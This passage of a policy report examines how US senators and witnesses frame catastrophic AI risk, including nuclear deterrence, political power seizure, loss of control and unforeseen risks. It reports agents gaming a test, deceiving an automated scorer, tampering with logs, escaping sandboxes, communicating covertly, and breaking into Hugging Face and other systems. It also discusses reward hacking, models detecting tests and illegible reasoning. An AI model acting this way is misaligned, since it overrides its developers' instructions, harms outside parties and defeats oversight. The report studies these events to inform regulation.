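At the Senate forum in December 2023, Omaar gave a hypothetical example of structural harm in which AI threatens nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's retaliatory forces, and war follows. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. The bill would not prevent the war in Omaar's example, because people decide to launch the weapons.

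Deterrence can survive considerable improvements in detection. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker must find all of them at the same time to escape retaliation. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is 1 in 100,000. At 50% each it is about 1 in 32, and at 90% about 59%. These detection rates are hypothetical, and assuming independence favours the defender, because a method that finds one submarine may well find the others.

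Nobody has shown publicly that AI can track submarines this well. But a country's leaders would have to guess how good their rival's AI was, and might prepare for the worst. They could build more weapons or plan to launch as soon as their sensors detected an attack, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it could not find submarines.

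### Does political harm count as catastrophic?

Nuclear war is obviously a catastrophe. The other three dangers are less clear cases, because they may kill nobody and need not involve any single event that an investigator could date or trace to a particular model.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree about what counts as political destabilisation, whereas they agree that a pandemic is harmful. After Hawley asked Altman about the manipulation of voters, The Spokesman-Review pointed out that Hawley had led the effort to object to the 2020 election results, on the false premise that some states had not followed the law. Many Democrats regard that effort as an attack on democracy, while many Republicans thought they were defending democracy.

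One way to judge whether political damage from AI is catastrophic is to ask whether the next election could undo it. By this test, most deception and persuasion is a present harm that is serious but reversible, since voters misled by an AI advertisement in 2026 can vote differently in 2028. If a group used AI to end free elections, voters could no longer undo the damage this way, and the catastrophe would be existential if the group's control were worldwide and permanent.

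It is hard to judge whether such control would be permanent. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the economy failed or the army changed sides. Portugal's lasted almost 50 years before army officers overthrew it in 1974. AI soldiers would not change sides unless somebody had designed them to, and cheap AI surveillance could find dissidents before they organised. But a regime that depended on AI would also have new weaknesses. For example, its systems might fail or someone else might take control of them. It seems reasonable to count a seizure of power as a catastrophic risk of unknown size, and to judge fakes and chatbots by whether they make such a seizure more likely.

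### The free-speech objection

American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and that protection covers some lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Critics of rules on AI fakes also argue that the officials enforcing them would belong to parties and would be tempted to find their opponents' advertisements more deceptive than their own. This would have been a practical problem in 2026, because about 80% of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project identified came from Republican candidates or their supporters.

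The Talarico advertisement is a hard case for a ban on deceptive content. The video was fake but the words were his, and a campaign could lawfully have hired an actor to read them. A court would have to decide whether the realistic face made the advertisement deceptive.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) counts 26 states that had passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections by 2025. Most require labels, but California, Minnesota and Texas chose outright bans. A federal judge put one of California's laws on hold because it might violate the First Amendment, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*.

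Labels restrict speech less than bans do, though they may not achieve much. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Candidates in states with these laws did not produce measurably less AI content overall, although federal races showed a modest difference. This is only a rough test, because the laws cover deceptive content, while the researchers counted all AI content.

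A rule against biased chatbots would raise an even harder problem, since the government would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer. Altman suggested in 2023 that people should know when they are talking to an AI. That approach avoids the problem of defining neutrality, though a chatbot may still persuade people after it has identified itself. The free-speech objection is much weaker against rules on military AI or hidden loyalties. For example, a law requiring an army to check its models for secret instructions would not restrict anyone's political opinions.

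### Why the danger drops out of legal texts

Of the dangers that witnesses describe to senators, political destabilisation is the one legislators most often leave out when they define catastrophic risk. American laws on frontier models define catastrophe mainly by deaths and property damage, and there is no agreed estimate of how much of either the loss of a democracy would cause. Including it would also invite a First Amendment challenge that could delay the rest of the law, and might lose the votes of senators who expected the other party to use the clause against them. Leaving the subject out can also look harmless because many states already have separate laws on election fakes.

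Companies have made a similar choice. OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion among the four dangers it would track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and AI acting on its own. The company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules instead. Exceptions include the European Union's category of "harmful manipulation" and a clause on civil liberties in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

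A seizure of power is the political danger that most plausibly counts as catastrophic, and separate laws on election fakes do nothing to prevent it. Laws on frontier models are also badly suited to preventing it. They regulate companies and rely on the government for enforcement, but the government itself might be the group that seizes power.

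## Loss of human control

Losing control of AI differs from a group using AI to seize power because it might leave no people in charge. Extinction warnings most often rest on this danger, which is hard to test because the most dangerous systems do not exist yet. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did some of what the warnings describe, on a small scale, which provides evidence for part of the argument.

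### The argument and its best-known critic

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that humans could lose control of AI. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell is co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to the Center for AI Policy, Russell reminded the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they surpass human abilities. Blumenthal had already raised the idea. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he describes a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off".

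The argument has four premises:

1. Companies are building AI systems that will be more capable than people.
2. Such systems may pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. Tests may fail to reveal this in time.
4. People may then be unable to correct the systems or switch them off.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of AI. Most witnesses have told senators only that this could happen, but Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect it. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

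Small disagreements about the premises can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He disputes each premise behind those fears.

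### Systems more capable than people

Bengio told the senators that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a few decades. By September 2026 some forecasts were much more definite. Kokotajlo testified that AI systems already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies, which were starting to train them to do the rest of the research process. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole process by the end of 2028, which he expects to lead quickly to superintelligence.

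In 2024 LeCun wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people. He argued that language models do not understand the physical world, lack lasting memory and cannot really plan.

LeCun's objection has become much weaker. In July 2026, agents built on language models kept up an attack for several days and divided the work among themselves, which requires the kind of planning at issue. He may still be right that some human abilities will require new designs, but researchers are looking for those designs, and a system competent only with computers could still do a great deal of damage.

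### Aims that nobody intended

Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so a machine that pursues a stated goal too well may destroy something they left out. Russell thought language models were worse in this respect because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its objectives themselves.

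A system can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and machines did not. In a public debate with him in 2019, Russell answered that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun thought that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could correct this fault as they correct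 others.

LeCun's answer depends on engineers being able to build in a safeguard and confirm that it works. He has proposed new designs with explicit goals and limits, which might make this possible, but the companies are not building them. They train language models to behave well and rely heavily on tests to check whether the training worked.

### What tests can miss

Kokotajlo gave the senators three reasons to expect tests to become less reliable. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. The models' reasoning is becoming harder to follow. They are also becoming so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence of what they did.

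The second reason concerns the chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. Researchers read these notes to find out what the model is trying to do. At the same hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months," according to Liu. The year before, researchers had found that one OpenAI model's reasoning was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand it. Hobbhahn said that training other models to translate such reasoning would be "a very brittle solution".

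LeCun compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable by building it, testing it and fixing what broke, without first needing a complete theory of safety. Most technology becomes safe this way, and the approach may work for AI as long as failures are visible and people survive them. But an AI system, unlike a jet engine, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which would hide failures from its developers.

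Russell preferred a comparison with nuclear power. Regulators once required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and later changed the limit to once in 10 million years. Designers could do the calculation because they understood the materials and the physics. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models, so nobody can do the same calculation for AI.

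### Correcting a system that has gone wrong

People can turn off a computer, but first they have to know that something is wrong. Kokotajlo described a company in which people have become like a board of directors and AI systems do all the work. The people would depend on the AI systems to explain what was happening. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had recently written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

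LeCun counters that people would have many well-behaved AI systems to help stop a badly behaved one. This is plausible if the well-behaved systems are at least as capable as the bad one and do not share its fault, but systems trained by similar methods may well share it.

In 2023 Russell asked for a kill switch that developers would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Amodei, testifying beside him, agreed that it made sense to require that systems can be shut down. After OpenAI's agents broke into other computers, two House members introduced a bill to require such a switch, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A switch helps only if somebody uses it before the system copies itself to a computer its developer does not control.

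People would also have to keep control of every new model. If each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control for good, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one of 50 would escape is about 40%. Lowering the chance for each model would make a large difference. Bengio told the senators that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He did not explain that number, and said some risk would remain because some people would ignore the rules.

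### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents running on them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate through an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July the company began dealing with a related security problem, but the leaders handling it did not realise that the agents were communicating. The repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the company resumed its tests.

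In one test, agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the most its models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had rebuilt the message board by 8 July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on it.

Three outside researchers later studied what the agents did: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to deceive it and tamper with the logs.

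OpenAI first said on 21 July that the models had attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's solutions (OpenAI 2026). Cotra, quoted in Platformer, found that most of the agents that carried out the attack were looking for information about the scorer. The scorer never made the check they had treated as a risk, so the attack did not improve their results.

The attack unfolded quickly:

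| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 | Agents break into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain limited private data |
| 13–19 | Agents turn to OpenAI's own networks and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| 19 | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
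| 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role |

OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions.

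OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent that hesitated because the attack went beyond its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents declined to join, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Hardly any considered telling a person. Platformer reported that an automated search of the records found three to six cases in which an agent briefly did.

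OpenAI also found that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Roll Call reported that, by the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. It did not say which company's models had reached those websites.

### What the investigators could see

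Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but no public body conducted a technical investigation. OpenAI agreed to let in outside researchers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

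The limits on what they could study mattered more. Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The inquiry therefore left out the earlier problems in training and most of the later break-in at OpenAI. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Hawley opened his own investigation in September. He called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and accused it of withholding important details from its August report, according to CyberScoop. Hawley gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, Mills reported. A senator can demand answers, but his staff may not be able to tell whether a technical answer is complete. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They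 wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a Claude agent used social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) during a test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. These cases show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but the rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks that agents completed without trouble.

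### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack and delayed some of its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it intended to release. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

These measures did not end the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. Later that month, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and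 built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The pauses are evidence that a company can stop when it wants to, but OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to resume. The second escape came within weeks of the first repairs, which suggests the company did not yet understand the problem well enough to fix it.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

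Hawley's subcommittee met on 30 September, during the second pause. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. None represented an AI company or shared LeCun's general scepticism. OpenAI told Roll Call that Altman's invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

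Painter thought it critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had done, according to his written statement (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Liu reports that Painter told the senators the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat and hide the cheating. This makes the incident more worrying in one way, since better protection for Hugging Face would not have dealt with the cheating.

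Kokotajlo was more concerned about what would come next. He expected that companies would run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July if they automated their research. He feared that if more capable systems misbehaved in the same way in a year or two, "we may not notice until it is too late".

He recommended making the AI industry far more transparent, so that outsiders could learn about incidents like the ones METR had not been allowed to investigate. He also recommended moving computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing this to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices.

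The second proposal would initially cut the computing power available for this research by four-fifths. Progress would slow by less than a factor of five, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments. Because the limit is a percentage, the amount allowed for research would also grow with a company's total computing power. If that total doubled every year, the company would have as much for research as before the limit in a little over two years. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety research from other research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both.

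But one advantage of the proposal is that people could check whether it was working. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed slowing down, but Kokotajlo said they had not yet meaningfully done so. If they did, he argued, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow.

Ohm discussed who should pay for damage caused by AI agents. State laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, as might federal rules against unfair business practices. Criminal law is a worse fit, because hacking laws often require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if nobody proves that it was careless.

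The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so Ohm's rule might not have covered it unless Congress counted the company as critical infrastructure. Liability is also a poor remedy for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It could still help indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for moderate accidents has a reason to fix faults that might later cause a catastrophe.

Several senators worried that restraint would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, Liu reported. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He may be right about what China's leaders want, but agents can go rogue against their developer's wishes, as OpenAI's did.

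### The incident as evidence about extinction

The July attack is strong evidence for the second premise, that AI systems may pursue aims nobody intended. No one at OpenAI asked the agents to attack another company, and some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. The attack also supports Russell's narrower point against LeCun, that AI systems can seek power without a built-in desire for it. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered login details and access that might be useful to the group. They had reason to do this without any such desire, because access was useful for almost anything they might try next.

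The evidence on existing safeguards is mixed. Kokotajlo noted that the models had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, so the tests had not predicted the attack. But OpenAI calculated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI produced these figures itself, after it knew what to look for. If the figures are right, OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm with existing methods that it had not used.

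As for the fourth premise, people did regain control. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI shut the model down, although nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs in May and the alert in July. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop, so they were far from acting together on a single plan.

Human extinction would require much more. An AI system would need a means of killing everyone, such as a pathogen, and an aim that led it to use that means. It would also have to keep going while governments tried to stop it. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and nothing they did shows that a later system would acquire such a means or such an aim. The attack makes it somewhat more credible that future AI systems will kill everyone, but it cannot prove that they will.

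Kokotajlo and LeCun could both have expected an accident like this from a new technology. If LeCun is right, such incidents should become rarer and milder as engineers correct the faults, whereas if Kokotajlo is right, they may become harder to notice. A fall in reported incidents would fit either view, and only investigators with enough access to look for hidden incidents could tell which was right. This is a good reason to adopt Kokotajlo's first recommendation even if his forecast is wrong.

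## Unforeseen risks

Researchers can look for evidence of the dangers described so far, but some people also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe of a kind nobody has yet thought of. Nobody can test this warning directly, but past surprises make it more plausible. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants because they were not flammable or poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. The original safety tests could not have revealed this, because nobody knew to look for it.

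People often call a known danger unforeseen because its size is hard to measure. For example, researchers do not know how much AI helps a would-be bioterrorist, but they know which experiments to run, and larger trials would give them a better estimate. Truly unforeseen dangers are more likely to come from abilities that a model's developers did not plan, or from interactions among many AI systems that tests of a single system would not reveal.

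Companies have begun to estimate the chance of faults they have not found. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. It listed as one limitation of this judgment that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers do not program most of a language model's abilities. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and develops other abilities in the process. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Hinton said that such a system has lots of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

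Hacking may be a more dangerous example. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on such tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

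In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked whether the improvement was real. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well models exploit software flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding new flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

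*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a personal essay, raises the suspicion that Anthropic deliberately trained for the hacking ability, but outsiders don't have the training records that could settle the question. Either way, people had foreseen the danger of hacking, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been tracking it since 2023. The ability still arrived sooner than expected, and an ability that nobody tests for could go unnoticed for longer.

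### Harm from many agents interacting

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

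Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study. When it worked in teams, its programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. For two weaker models, the difference was about five points or less. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore could not have predicted the sepsis result by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

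None of the agents had a harmful goal. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which mostly kept to their own parts. The teams were less likely than a single agent to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix the problem. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage. This explanation worked less well for the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, but the teams did much better with a written safety specification and one agent in charge of safety.

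Agents that work for different people can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers whose agents shared an overnight computing budget. When one Claude Opus 5 agent acted for everyone, it achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen.

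Both studies were simulations, and their worst outcomes were far from catastrophic. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. But the studies are good evidence that a group of agents can fail at something one agent does well, so a company that tests its agents one at a time will miss some faults.

### Reasons to act early

The best-known argument for acting early is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They had in mind threats that somebody could at least describe, so applying the principle to a danger that nobody can name needs more support.

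Some of that support comes from the possibility that the harm would be irreversible. Governments can wait for a reversible harm to appear and then learn from it, but waiting is much riskier if the first disaster could leave no chance to recover. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance to someone who dies of a disease that AI would have helped to cure sooner.

Legislators who wait for proof of a risk may also end up writing rules for outdated models. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Congress often takes longer than two years to pass a law.

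### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts offer little reassurance that legislators will have time to respond. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

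The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

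This record is a good reason to distrust a plan that depends on a dangerous ability being decades away. It is much weaker evidence that the ability will cause a disaster, because Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue. He also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

Some forecasters predicted the pace of AI progress accurately or overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for one hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a hacking test (they predicted 62%, and the result was 82%) and slightly overestimated it on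 a programming test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later revised that estimate to about 75%.

People who forecast AI progress well may not be any better at judging its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. Researchers also cannot score forecasts of unforeseen dangers, because nobody thought to ask about them.

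### Objections to acting on unnamed dangers

A warning about an unnamed danger is impossible to refute, because however many years pass safely, whoever gave it can say the disaster has not happened yet. Techzine's *Anthropic’s AI fearmongering isn’t what it appears to be* raises a similar objection to warnings about self-improving AI. It argues that many things cannot be ruled out, so people should wait for evidence or early signs. Waiting is sensible if the signs appear early enough to act on.

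A warning about unforeseen risks can justify almost any rule, including opposite ones. A government could ban companies from publishing their models because someone might misuse them in a way nobody has imagined, or require publication because a few companies might misuse models that only they control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that a principle against risky choices forbids both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks.

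Caution can hinder useful work even when nothing goes wrong, as biologists found when Anthropic's safeguards blocked ordinary research. Omaar made this point about the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole, arguing that it would have been misguided to halt physics research. Physicists had good reason to dismiss that fear, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural experiment with superintelligence.

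Omaar thought policymakers should not ignore the risk, and suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for AI with general, human-like intelligence, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known critics of predictions of imminent superintelligence, also insist in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean predictable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to do to guard against surprises.

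### How much prevention is worth

One way to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, so spending up to that much would be worthwhile if it eliminated the risk. A measure that only halved the risk would be worth up to $50 million.

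With an unnamed danger, nobody knows the probability, and the answer changes enormously with it:

| Invented probability of a $1 trillion loss | Most that complete prevention is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |

Averaging the possibilities doesn't help much. Suppose a senator is 99% confident that the probability is 1 in 10 million but allows a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 10,000, which again justifies spending about $100 million. Nearly all of that sum comes from the 1 in 100 estimate, which the senator considers 99% likely to be wrong. If the senator gave that estimate a 10% chance of being right, the sum would rise to about $1 billion, and at 0.1% it would fall to about $10 million. Without evidence for choosing among these percentages, the calculation mostly reflects the senator's first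 guess.

If the harm from extinction has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies unlimited spending to prevent it. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to stop a safety rule, since the rule might also lead to extinction in some unforeseen way. It makes more sense to start with measures that are cheap, that would be useful anyway, or that help people estimate the probability.

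### Tools that do not require naming the danger

Several bills before Congress use tools that can work, at least partly, against dangers nobody has named. One is general testing, which involves giving a model varied tasks and watching for anything unexpected. Even a test of one ability can reveal something else. The UK AISI was measuring the hacking skill of Claude Mythos 5, but in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test created some of the risk, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which is no longer its standard practice.

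Testers can also run out of tests that are hard enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Some faults appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic, after an initial review. Outside testers also need the company's permission. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time.

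Incident reporting can catch dangers that testing misses if they first appear in a mild form. British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer in 1985 because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected refrigerants. But companies can report only the incidents they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While preparing material for METR, the company came across records it had overlooked, which led it to a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. If companies had to share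 such reports, others using that partner could check their own tests.

Emergency stop powers suit fast-developing dangers, because an official can order a shutdown knowing that something is going wrong without knowing why. Like Russell's kill switch, they depend on somebody noticing the problem in time. They are also easy to abuse, since an official could act on a vague suspicion, and shutting down a model that hospitals depend on could harm patients. Congress could limit the damage by making each order expire within days unless the government produced evidence for it.

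Liability leaves the search for dangers to the company, which knows its system best. But in a negligence case, courts usually ask whether a careful company could have foreseen the harm, so a company might pay nothing for harm that was unforeseeable. Strict liability, which Ohm recommended for some harms, largely avoids this problem, but a company still cannot pay more than it has. In the example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, a company worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the damage, so it would have a financial reason to spend only $10 million on prevention instead of $100 million.

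Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference and would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies they covered. But to set a price, insurers need some idea of how likely a disaster is. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the largest possible accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government agreed to pay for part of the damage and capped the industry's liability. A similar law could make AI insurable, but the public would bear much of the cost of the worst disasters, and companies would have less reason to prevent them.

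## How enacted laws define catastrophic risk

While senators debated these dangers, the European Union, California and New York passed laws addressing several of them. Legislators had to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, which models to cover and what to require of the companies that build them. The two states set figures for deaths and damage, while the EU used a broad description with no figures.

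### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

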